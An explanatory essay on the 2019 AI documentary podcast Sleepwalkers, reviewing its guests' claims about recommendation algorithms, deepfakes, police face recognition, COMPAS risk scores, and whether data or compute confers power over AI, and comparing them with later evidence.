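# The expert interviews on the Sleepwalkers podcast and what they said about AI risk

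## What was Sleepwalkers, and whom did it interview?

*Sleepwalkers* is a documentary podcast about artificial intelligence (AI). The American broadcaster iHeartMedia published its only full season in ten weekly episodes, from 2 May to 4 July 2019. Oz Woloshyn hosted the show with Karah Preiss. Their forty-five guests included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, the legal scholar Lina Khan and the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig. The conversations covered dating, policing, work, medicine and war. The season came out more than three years before ChatGPT, when most people encountered AI through smart speakers or video recommendations.

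Journalists and producers, not AI researchers, made *Sleepwalkers*. *New iHeartRadio Original Podcast “Sleepwalkers” Explores the AI Revolution* (2019), iHeartMedia's press release for the launch, describes Woloshyn as an Emmy and Peabody winner, and Preiss as a former host of a *Huffington Post* science show and co-founder of Belletrist, an online community for readers. iHeartRadio made the series with Unusual Productions. Julian Weller was the producer, and Mangesh Hattikudur and Woloshyn were the executive producers. The company also broadcast the first episode on its radio stations the night before the podcast appeared, so it clearly wanted a general audience. According to the release, the series would show how people could use AI "without letting it take over completely".

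Woloshyn said he wanted to make the show because of Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the US Senate in April 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data. He took the title from *The Sleepwalkers*, Christopher Clark's history of how Europe's governments went to war in 1914.

### The ten episodes

The table is based on the episode descriptions on iHeartPodcasts' *Sleepwalkers* page. It lists each guest's 2019 position at the first episode that credits them, and only their surname at later episodes. Moretti's job title comes from *Sleepwalkers Podcast* (Darg, 2019), a notice on her employer's website.

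| Episode | Date (2019) | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepwalking | 2 May | Online dating, terrorism, screen addiction | Tristan Harris (Center for Humane Technology); Gillian Brockell (*Washington Post*); Yasmin Green (Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet); Helen Fisher (Match.com) |
| Chocolate Chicken Chicken Cake | 9 May | AI that makes films, poems, music and recipes | Ross Goodwin and Oscar Sharp (makers of the film *Sunspring*); Janelle Shane (AI Weirdness); Drew Silverstein (Amper); Sebastian Thrun (Kitty Hawk; founder of Google X); Cristóbal Valenzuela (Runway ML) |
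| The Watchmen | 16 May | Surveillance; prediction in criminal justice | Ian Bremmer (Eurasia Group); Kai-Fu Lee (Sinovation Ventures); Mary Haskett and Alex Kilpatrick (Blink Identity); Lisa Talia Moretti (head of user research, Methods); Glenn Rodriguez (Center for Community Alternatives); Ben Singleton (New York police); Jason Tashea (Justice Codes) |
| Poker Face | 23 May | Machines that read emotion; smart speakers | Poppy Crum (chief scientist, Dolby Laboratories); Jaron Lanier (Microsoft); Lee; Moretti |
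| Truth to Power | 30 May | Misinformation and deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings of things that did not happen) | Nathaniel Gleicher (Facebook); John Micklethwait (Bloomberg News); Jose Sotelo (Lyrebird); Danielle Citron (Maryland Carey Law); Hany Farid (Dartmouth); David Kirkpatrick (Techonomy) |
| The New Deal | 6 June | The power of technology companies | Astro Teller (X, Alphabet's research laboratory); Lina Khan (Columbia Law School); Sal Candido and Pamela Desrochers (Loon, also Alphabet); Jack Clark (OpenAI); Jamie Susskind (author of *Future Politics*) |
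| Dull, Dirty, Dangerous | 13 June | Robots, jobs and food | Bremmer; Lee; Gill Pratt (Toyota Research Institute); George Kantor (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute); Walter Kankowski (fast-food regular) |
| What Could Possibly Go Wrong? | 20 June | Autonomous weapons | Arati Prabhakar (former head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency); Richard Danzig (former Navy Secretary); Paul Scharre (author of *Army of None*); Jonathan Wilson (former Navy SEAL) |
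| Algorithm, M.D. | 27 June | Diagnosis, brain signals, genomes | Siddhartha Mukherjee (physician and author); Regina Barzilay (MIT); Andy Schwartz (University of Pittsburgh); Thrun; Pratt |
| Deus Ex Machina | 4 July | What makes people human | Yuval Noah Harari (author of *Sapiens*); Bryony Cole (Future of Sex); Noe Socha (musician); Thrun; Schwartz |

About a third of these people worked for companies or laboratories that built or financed the technology they discussed, and four of them worked for Alphabet. The season runs a little over six hours, or about eight minutes per guest including narration, so most guests had time to make a claim and give an example but not to defend the claim fully.

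### How the hosts arranged the disagreements

The hosts recorded their guests separately, so any argument a listener hears between two guests comes from the editors cutting from one interview to another.

The clearest case is in iHeartRadio's *Algorithm, M.D.* (2019), where Mukherjee warns about overdiagnosis. A scan picks up a harmless spot, a biopsy follows, and the patient suffers for nothing. He wants doctors to find the early cancers that are likely to kill and to reassure everybody else. The hosts then cut to Thrun, who says he loves Mukherjee as a person but that any doctor who thinks less data is better is "irresponsible". Mukherjee had said that some findings lead to harmful treatment, not that less data is better. His view is compatible with wanting more data if the data separates dangerous tumours from harmless ones. In the edit, Mukherjee's next words are about the place of death's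 unpredictability in human life, so Thrun's charge goes unanswered. The two seem to have disagreed, but less than the edit suggests.

Elsewhere the hosts put a personal story beside an expert's account. Barzilay provides both in *Algorithm, M.D.*, since she began to work on cancer detection after doctors had missed her own tumour on earlier mammograms. In iHeartRadio's *Poker Face* (2019), Preiss visits a friend in New Jersey whose small son asks a Google speaker for bedtime stories, and Hattikudur recalls his four-year-old stomping around the house and shouting pizza orders to an Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that the family did not own. Crum, the most hopeful speaker in that episode, recalls that her dying uncle, silent for days, asked the Alexa in his hospital room to play Al Green.

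Stories of this kind show a listener what is at stake, but they are weak evidence of how often such things happen. The hosts were not always careful with the figures that might have shown this. *Poker Face* says that more than 118 million American households have a smart speaker and calls that half of the country. The United States had fewer than 130 million households at the time, so 118 million would have been nearly all of them.

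Woloshyn and Preiss also gave verdicts of their own. Preiss concluded from her interview with Barzilay that the point was to hand doctors sharper tools and not to replace them. At the end of *Poker Face* Woloshyn argued that people would do better to shape this technology as citizens acting together than as lone consumers hunting for a bargain, and then closed on an open question about whether it would become a safety net or a spider's web. The order of speakers does some quiet work here as well. Crum, who favours more monitoring, is the last guest heard in *Poker Face*, and neither Lanier nor Moretti gets to answer her. Mukherjee has the same advantage in *Algorithm, M.D.*

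Some guests had a financial or competitive interest in the subjects they discussed. The hosts told listeners that OpenAI, which employed Clark, competed with the firms he was criticising. Lee's fund had invested in a facial recognition company, which is relevant to anything he said about surveillance in *The Watchmen*. A week later, he argued in *Poker Face* that programmers can remove prejudice from automated decisions, and the hosts introduced him in that episode by his earlier work at Google China and Apple. iHeartMedia also had an interest, because much of *Poker Face* is about the dangers of smart speakers and the company listed them among the devices that carry its app.

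### Machine learning, compute and the black box

Most software follows rules that a person wrote. In *Algorithm, M.D.*, Schwartz described a system that works in nearly this way. His team placed electrodes in the brain of a paralysed woman so that she could move a robotic arm. Each neuron there fires at a rate that depends on the direction she means to move, and Schwartz compared the signal to a Geiger counter, whose clicks come faster near a radioactive source. The sum of many neurons' signals gives the intended movement, which is a rule that a person can state in a sentence and check.

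Machine learning is for problems where nobody can state the rule. Barzilay's team wanted to estimate a woman's future risk of breast cancer from a mammogram, and no radiologist could say which faint patterns to look for. So the team gave a program tens of thousands of old mammograms, together with the outcome for each woman. The program uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to turn the brightness of the dots in an image into a prediction. It compares the prediction with what happened, shifts the numbers slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this with many thousands of images. The episode's narration describes the finished model as comparing each new mammogram with tens of thousands of others, which is not quite right. After training, the model no longer needs the old images, because what it learned from them is stored in the numbers.

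Two guests in *Poker Face* said that training data often comes from people who do not know they are supplying it. Lanier said the companies behind free translation services gather tens of millions of example phrases every day because slang and news keep changing. Moretti said Amazon used what people said to each Alexa device to train all the others.

Compute is the field's word for computing power. Suppose a network has a hundred million adjustable numbers, and its makers show it fifty thousand images twenty times each. That is a million passes through a hundred million numbers, or at least a hundred trillion multiplications. Using the finished network on one new image takes a single pass, which is why the skin-cancer program by Thrun and his colleagues, described in *Algorithm, M.D.*, could run on an iPhone. Training a large model takes far more compute than running it once, so only those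 who can pay for the machines can train the largest ones.

Thrun explained that anyone who opens up a trained network finds "hundreds of millions of numbers" and cannot tell from them why it called a spot cancerous. Engineers call such a system a black box because they can see what goes in and what comes out, but not the reasons for the output. Thrun told people who worry about this that doctors are black boxes too, because nobody can open a doctor's brain. Mukherjee partly supported him, citing brain-scan studies in which doctors seemed to diagnose by recognising patterns, much as one recognises a rhinoceros, rather than by working down the list of eliminations that textbooks describe.

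The comparison only partly holds. A patient can ask a doctor for reasons and argue with them, even if the doctor partly constructed those reasons after deciding. An engineer can run a network on ten thousand old cases and count its mistakes, which nobody can easily do with a doctor. The hosts went on to apply the term to the brain, the genome and death, stretching it until it meant little more than "hard to predict".

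### Which risks got an episode

Most of the season's episodes deal with a recognisable danger. They cover software that holds people's attention and steers their beliefs, police and courts that rely on predictions, machines that read emotions, faked video, companies with the reach of governments, lost jobs, weapons that fire without a person's approval, and patients who learn more about their future than they can bear. The second and last episodes are more about what remains special about people. Prejudice in automated decisions comes up in episodes on other subjects. The podcast did not cover the mining and child labour behind the hardware until *Modern Alchemy*, a bonus episode on cobalt in August 2021.

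No episode is devoted to the well-known worry that an AI might pursue a goal its makers never intended, because they specified the goal badly or because training instilled a different one. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had brought this idea to a wide readership five years earlier. None of the ten descriptions that iHeartPodcasts published mentions it, though a description leaves out much of a conversation lasting half an hour or more and would not record a guest's passing remark.

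In *Poker Face*, Lanier touches on the subject but doesn't pursue it. He mentions HAL, the computer that kills crew members in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and is astonished that people saw the film and still bought a round talking device for their homes. He grants that big computational systems can be "a little out of control", but he objects to treating them as living things with a will of their own, because that lets the people who build and profit from them deny responsibility for the results. In *Algorithm, M.D.*, Mukherjee assumes that a network classifies only what a human has told it to classify.

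Both of them may be right about that, but the worry about unintended goals would remain. A program can pursue the wrong goal without being alive, and the person who sets the goal can set it badly. Lanier's argument is about who should answer for a machine's behaviour, which leaves open whether the machine will do what those people meant.

### The return as Kill Switch

Woloshyn and Preiss never released a second season, though they told listeners in iHeartRadio's *AI & Us*, a bonus episode from January 2020, that they were hard at work on one. Two more bonus episodes followed, and the podcast directory podm8 lists mostly introductions to other programmes on the feed until early 2023.

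The podcast returned on 9 April 2025 with a seven-minute episode called *Sleepwalkers Is Back*, a new host, Dexter Thomas, and a new name, *Kill Switch*. According to the description on Kaleidoscope's *kill switch* page, people who had heard the first season weren't asleep when everything changed, because "a whole lot of what we explored is now reality".

The description is the show's own advertising, and it names no guest or forecast to support its claims. Kaleidoscope's *Introducing* (2025), a two-minute trailer released a week later, gives examples. Thomas mentions a Facebook picture of Jesus with shrimp arms and true-crime shows written by ChatGPT. In one clip, a speaker recounts that the maker of such videos defended them on the grounds that no real victims were involved. Another speaker describes police officers who trust software to lead them to the right suspect, which was also the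 subject of the first full episode, on 23 April.

These examples match parts of the 2019 season: the faked pictures match *Truth to Power*, the machine-written scripts match *Chocolate Chicken Chicken Cake*, and the police software matches *The Watchmen*. But police in New York were already using AI when Woloshyn and Preiss visited them in 2019, so police use of AI in 2025 shows that the subject was still relevant, not that anyone had predicted it. The trailer has no examples involving medicine, war or jobs lost to machines.

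## What did guests say about systems that persuade, watch and score people?

Gillian Brockell, a *Washington Post* journalist, drew the technology industry's attention with an open letter she wrote in December 2018, after her son was stillborn. Facebook and Instagram had correctly inferred that she was pregnant and kept showing her ads for baby goods. When she clicked to say the ads no longer applied, the software treated this as a sign that she had given birth and showed her more. Nobody at the companies meant to hurt her, but their programs made guesses about her that she could neither see nor properly correct. Several other *Sleepwalkers* guests worried about the same problem in politics, policing and parole.

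### Persuasion

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, appeared in the same episode as Brockell. He argued that YouTube steers viewers toward extreme material because such material holds their attention. YouTube earns money from advertising, so it benefits when people keep watching. Its recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses what a user sees next, learns from what kept earlier viewers watching. If conspiracy theories hold people's attention, the algorithm will learn to recommend them without anyone programming it to favour them.

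Harris illustrated the scale with Alex Jones, the American conspiracy broadcaster. If Jones's videos had 2 billion views and only one in a thousand convinced the viewer, he reasoned, there would be 2 million believers. But one person can account for many of those 2 million views. If each believer had watched and believed a hundred videos, there would be only 20,000 believers. The one-in-a-thousand rate is also an assumption, and the calculation leaves out how viewers reached the videos. Many will have subscribed to Jones or followed a link from elsewhere.

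Researchers have since tested whether YouTube's recommendations steer viewers toward extreme or partisan videos, with mixed results. Haroon and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 automated accounts that imitated viewers of different political leanings. Problematic channels, such as extremist and conspiratorial ones, made up at most 2.5% of the recommendations, but more than a third of the accounts were recommended at least one. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to track what Americans watched and found that people who watched extremist channels mostly subscribed to them already or arrived through links outside YouTube. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) gave pairs of bots the viewing history of a real person, then let one follow YouTube's recommendations while the other kept to the person's actual choices. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched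 less partisan videos than those that kept to the person's choices.

The later audits count against the idea that the present algorithm routinely turns moderate viewers into extremists, but they don't quite refute Harris. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, so these audits examined a system that the company had changed, partly under pressure from critics like him. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change minds by building a video site and manipulating what it offered to nearly 9,000 people. They found little effect on political opinions, but their experiments were too short to detect a change that takes years.

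Yasmin Green of Alphabet's Jigsaw used the same kind of targeting for the opposite purpose. Her team's Redirect Method placed ads beside Google searches that suggested an interest in joining ISIS. The ads linked to existing videos that countered the group's propaganda, including testimony from defectors and footage of life under its rule. In an eight-week pilot, the ads drew about 320,000 people, who watched half a million minutes of video, about a minute and a half each.

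Those figures show that the method reaches people, but not that it dissuades them. In a RAND Corporation assessment of a later American campaign, Helmus and Klein (2018) could measure clicks and viewing time but not whether anyone had changed their mind. Some who clicked may have been journalists or students.

Harris replied to Green by asking who has the authority to decide which searches deserve redirecting. The answer is fairly easy for ISIS, because governments had outlawed the group and its recruits faced prison or death. It is much harder for a lawful political movement. A company that can quietly move people away from one view can do the same with another, and Green's good intentions don't settle who should hold that power. But Harris's objection applies equally to ordinary recommendations, which also redirect people without asking them.

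In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they designed their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about children's safety. These verdicts support Harris's broader complaint that companies design products to hold attention at the user's expense, but neither jury had to decide whether YouTube makes people more extreme.

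### Deepfakes

Danielle Citron, a law professor, told the hosts that people were already using deepfakes to harass women. Stanford CIS's *How Deepfakes Scramble Our Sense of True and False*, an extract from a *WIRED* article about the podcast, recounts the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist. After she criticised a Hindu nationalist party, somebody circulated a pornographic video altered to show her. Citron expected similar attacks on politicians and chief executives. She also feared that once people knew convincing fakes existed, a liar caught on a genuine recording could dismiss it as fake.

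Jose Sotelo's company, Lyrebird, made voice-copying software. The World (2017) reported that it could copy a voice from as little as one minute of recording. The software could also give people losing their speech to disease a synthetic version of their own voice. The episode's producers promised listeners both people who used deepfakes "for good" and people who fought them. But a program can't distinguish a patient's old recordings from a stranger's. Lyrebird could ask its own customers for consent, but that safeguard didn't apply to other firms' software.

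Hany Farid worked on detecting deepfakes. *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), which he published with Agarwal and other colleagues, describes a method based on mannerisms. It uses hours of genuine video of a politician to measure how the head and parts of the face move together in speech. A fake often keeps the impersonator's movements, which don't match the politician's pattern. The method needs a separate model for each person it protects, so it suits presidents, who are few and constantly on camera, but it didn't help most of the women Citron was worried about.

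The hosts met Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, at the company's headquarters. He had less need to judge whether a picture was real, because his job was to stop hackers and covert influence campaigns, as he explained to Warzel (2020). He told PBS that investigators might spend months on a sophisticated group, "looking for a needle in a haystack", while the company removed fake accounts in bulk to shrink the haystack. This method can catch a Russian operation that uses only true photographs, but it does much less against a fake that ordinary users share because they believe or enjoy it.

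Both defences have weakened since. Farid told Science Friday in January 2026 that people do no better than chance at spotting AI-made images. By July, according to Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), fakes were evading tools he had built. Facebook ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025, and OpenAI and Google dropped their bans on photorealistic images of real people, according to WNYC's *Avoiding Fake News in the AI Era*. Lawfare says influence campaigns are hard to detect partly because of cuts to the teams that did Gleicher's kind of work. It gives the example of GoLaxy, a company with ties to Chinese intelligence, whose leaked documents describe a system that builds psychological profiles and generates durable false personas. Nobody has reliably measured how many people such a system persuades.

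Woloshyn interviewed Farid again for *Liar, Liar, Deepfakes on Fire w/ Hany Farid* (2025). Farid said that nothing now stops an ordinary person from making a fake and that recommendation algorithms then spread it. In a later case, federal authorities in May 2025 were investigating someone who posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in calls and texts to prominent Republicans. Crooked Media's *How AI Is Weaponizing Voicemail* quotes reports that the caller may have used AI to copy her voice. NPR's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (2026) describes fake videos in which the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel comments on the week's politics while the real Kimmel is on holiday.

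Farid estimates that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). That figure depends heavily on what counts as fake, and Farid has a commercial interest in the problem because he co-founded GetReal, a detection company, as 404 Media's *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)* notes. There is a firmer estimate for sexual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

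Citron's first warning has therefore come true. The evidence for her second is mixed. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested how Americans reacted to reports of real political scandals, some followed by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but it mostly failed when they had seen video. The experiments predate today's more convincing fake video, so the result may not last.

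The law has moved furthest on sexual images. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Political fakes are much harder to legislate against in the United States, because a ban can easily cover satire too. A federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes in August 2025.

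### Surveillance

A mistaken face match, like a fake, can place someone at a scene where they never were. Police software converts a face from a camera image into a list of numbers, compares it with those for a database of known photographs, and returns the closest matches. If the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, the closest match is an innocent person who looks similar.

Benjamin Singleton of the New York police told the hosts of *The Watchmen* that a face match alone does not justify an arrest. Detectives are supposed to treat it as a lead and find other evidence. Mary Haskett, whose company Blink Identity sells face recognition for event entrances, doubted that the police could restrain themselves. She argued that they will not give up a tool that helps them, so legislators must set the limits. Her view is notable because she sells the technology, though rules for the police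 would not necessarily have reduced her company's business.

On the day the episode came out, Clare Garvie of Georgetown University published *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), which described how New York detectives tried to identify a man from a blurred picture of him stealing beer. Face recognition software found no match. One detective thought the thief looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead and arrested a man from the results. Singleton's rule would not have prevented this, because it covers what officers do after a match, not which images they use for the search.

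The 2025 arrest of Trevis Williams showed a deeper weakness in the rule. A woman in Manhattan had reported a delivery man for exposing himself. The software offered Williams as a possible match, detectives put his picture in a photo line-up, and the woman picked him out. Police then had a witness as well as a match, but her choice added little independent evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man on camera, so a witness who had seen that man was likely to choose him too. Williams was about eight inches taller and some 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone placed him miles away. He spent two days in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

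By January 2025, *Washington Post* reporters had counted at least eight wrongful arrests like his across the country. Kaleidoscope lists their lead reporter, Douglas MacMillan, as the guest on the first full episode of *Kill Switch*. The reporters also found that 15 police departments had arrested people on a match without any independent evidence. Eight is few compared with the thousands of searches police run each year, but it is a minimum because many people never learn that software picked them out.

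Haskett was right that the police would keep the tool, but her remedy has had uneven results. San Francisco banned police use of face recognition two days before the episode, and other cities followed. New Orleans had an ordinance restricting it, but MacMillan's team found in 2025 that police there had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network. Detroit adopted some of the strictest rules in the country only in 2024, to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested. The rules now forbid an arrest based only on a match followed by a line-up, the same sequence that later led New York police to jail Trevis Williams.

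Ian Bremmer, the founder of the political risk firm Eurasia Group, discussed the use of such tools abroad, in China and Syria, where courts and newspapers offer far less protection against a government that has them. The show gave listeners a false picture of China. The episode's description, which Kaleidoscope still carries, says cameras monitor citizens "to decide their social credit score", which wrongly implies that every Chinese person has a single score that cameras raise and lower.

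No such national score exists. Vincent Brussee, who studied the system for the German research institute MERICS, and the legal scholar Jeremy Daum both describe a loose collection of databases and blacklists, much of it about companies. The best known is a court list of people who have failed to obey judgments, usually by not paying a debt. The authorities use it to restrict travel, and by the end of 2018 they had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets. Some towns tried giving citizens points, but clerks mostly assigned them from paperwork, and many residents ignored the schemes.

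China's surveillance is still severe. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang and found that it flagged Muslims for investigation for reasons such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. That system supports Bremmer's concern better than the imaginary score does, though the accumulated data may also give Chinese companies an advantage.

Poppy Crum of Dolby Laboratories expected monitoring to detect more of what happens inside people. In iHeartRadio's *Poker Face*, she described tracking an audience's suspense by measuring the carbon dioxide in its breath. She also argued that old people who accept such monitoring might be able to live outside a care home for ten more years, provided nobody tracks them without their knowledge. Jaron Lanier compared programmers who defer to their own systems to an economist who lets people starve because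 the invisible hand requires it, though he did not discuss emotion reading directly.

### Risk scores

Glenn Rodriguez had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation when a New York parole board turned him down in 2016. The board had a high risk score for him from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Rodriguez found that an official had answered one of the questions about him wrongly, but he could not show how much the error mattered because the company treated the weight of each answer as a trade secret. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler recounted in 2017 that nobody corrected the score and that he had to persuade the board to release him despite it. He succeeded at his next hearing.

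Other people have found ways around a score. In *Poker Face*, Lisa Talia Moretti described students who typed "Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford" in white letters on their CVs so that recruiting software would read the words but a human wouldn't see them. The students could guess what would score well and try again with the next employer, whereas Rodriguez faced a single parole board and had no way to experiment.

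Jason Tashea, the founder of Justice Codes, attributed the board's behaviour to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. A score looks objective, and an official who overrules it will be held responsible for any crime that follows.

The hosts then told listeners what the news organisation ProPublica had found about COMPAS, but not how Northpointe, the company that made it, had replied. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues examined more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend within two years as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups, since about 63% of the black defendants who received one did reoffend, as did 59% of the white defendants.

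Both sets of figures are correct. ProPublica wanted people who would not reoffend to run the same risk of a false warning in each group, while Northpointe wanted warnings to be equally reliable in each group. An invented example shows why a score usually can't do both. A score is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, it flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of its warnings are right.

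| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the score catches (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| All warnings (60% of them right) | 500 | 300 |
| False warnings | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of them wrongly flagged | 40% | 17% |

The gap comes entirely from the different rates of reoffending. In general, let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *c* the share of reoffenders the score catches, and *v* the share of its warnings that are right. Then the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags is

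*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

If both groups have the same *c* and *v* but different *p*, the results must differ. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The exceptions are cases where the groups reoffend at equal rates or the score makes no mistakes.

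Somebody therefore has to choose. Bringing Group A's false warnings down to 17% while keeping its warnings 60% right would mean catching only about 129 of its 500 reoffenders. The alternative is to raise Group B's false warnings to 40% as well, but then barely four in ten warnings there would be right, and another 160 harmless people would be flagged. Kai-Fu Lee's suggestion in *Poker Face* that programmers remove characteristics they consider inappropriate does not help here, because COMPAS never included a question about a defendant's race.

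The Broward data recorded arrests and charges, not crimes, and neither side's calculations can correct for that. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's reoffending rate will look higher than it is. A score can then predict arrests equally well across groups and still be unfair about how people actually behave.

Farid, the deepfake specialist, has also tested whether people are right to trust the score. Dressel and Farid (2018) gave online volunteers a short description of each of 1,000 Broward defendants. The volunteers' pooled guesses were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A parole board that relies on such a score instead of a man's record gives up useful information for very little benefit.

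Officials do not always defer to such systems, though. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the judges released somewhat more people at first, then moved back toward their earlier practices. Tashea's warning fits those judges less well than it fits Rodriguez's parole board and the detectives who arrested Trevis Williams.

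## Who would hold power over AI, and could people stay in control of AI weapons?

Parole boards and police departments get their software from companies, and some companies and countries will have far more say over AI than others. *Sleepwalkers* guests disagreed about what would determine which ones, but the hosts never compared their answers.

Kai-Fu Lee and Ian Bremmer thought power over AI would come from data, which favours China. Lee had argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that people in China, who pay, order meals and hire bicycles by phone, leave far richer records of daily life than Americans do. State surveillance adds more data. But Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, expected data to matter less and compute to matter more.

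### Data or compute

Clark's evidence was that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years. That implies just over 18 doublings, or one about every four months. His source, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), gives a doubling time of 3.4 months because the growth actually took a little over five years. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, compute would have grown only sevenfold.

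The figure describes the programs that used the most compute, not typical ones. OpenAI also listed results that needed little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Training it took roughly a twenty-thousandth of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program at the top of the chart. A good idea can therefore take little compute to discover, even if companies later spend fortunes exploiting it.

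According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That is slower than the growth Clark described, but it still amounts to an increase of about 10,000 times.

Chinese models have not taken the lead, though they should have by now if data had decided the matter. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Estimates for 2026 vary. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7%. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind.

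How far Chinese models trail American ones depends much on the test. On one set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI scored DeepSeek at 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The choice of tests also affects a more recent ranking by the firm Artificial Analysis. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an essay on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports that the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth in December with 47 points to the leader's 65. It had ranked fourth before the firm introduced harder tests in October.

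The American government has acted as though Clark was right. It treats advanced AI chips as dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and has restricted their export to China since 2022. A rule that took effect in November 2026 also restricts the computing power Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. If it loses that access entirely, Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, expects to take a year or more between major releases instead of six months, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

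Training compute alone does not determine how well a model performs, though. By Epoch AI's estimates, the American model Grok 3 took nearly ninety times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1, which came out a month earlier, and scored no better. This is partly because R1 reasons at length before it answers, which shifts some of the computation from training to use.

Data still matters too, but not quite the kind Lee had in mind. Chinese developers train their models on the answers of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, which found that the developers' methods were growing more sophisticated. American companies now try to block distillation, and one of The Business Times' sources partly blamed those safeguards for the delay of another Chinese firm's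 flagship model. So some of the most useful data comes from models that took enormous amounts of compute to train.

A lead in capability may also matter less than it seems. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, warns that cheap, openly available Chinese models could win over users worldwide while American models remain slightly more capable.

Clark also warned that the cost of compute would move AI research out of universities and into private laboratories. Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025) introduces him as a co-founder of Anthropic, a private laboratory that he and other former OpenAI employees went on to start in 2021. No university can pay for research on Anthropic's scale. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third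 quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

### Consumers and citizens

Even Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a few others, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. If Clark was right about compute, some of the companies that already dominated the internet in 2019 would gain power over AI too.

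Lina Khan worried about the power of such companies. She distinguished what people want as consumers from what they need as citizens. A shopper gains from low prices and fast delivery, but as a citizen, the same person may object to one company setting the terms on which thousands of businesses can reach their customers. Since the late 1970s, American courts had mostly judged monopolies by their effect on consumers, especially on prices. A free search engine looks harmless by that test. Khan wanted the government to use antitrust law, the law against monopolies, to limit private power as well as high prices.

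Jamie Susskind agreed that these firms were powerful but objected to calling them states or utilities. Unlike a state, Google cannot tax or imprison people. A water company supplies the same water to every house, whereas a search engine or social network influences what people know and say. If he is right, rules written for states and utilities may not suit these firms.

Loon, the Alphabet company that two guests discussed, illustrates his point. It used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access in places without phone masts, which sounds like a utility. But Alphabet closed Loon in January 2021, six months after it began commercial service in Kenya, because it could not cut costs enough. Governments normally require utilities to protect their customers better than that.

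Astro Teller, who runs Alphabet's laboratory X, described how X reviews the ethics of its own projects. People inside a project may well notice dangers that an outsider would miss, but they work for the company that hopes to profit from it. A company can also drop its commitments, as Google, X's sister company, did in February 2025 when it abandoned its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons.

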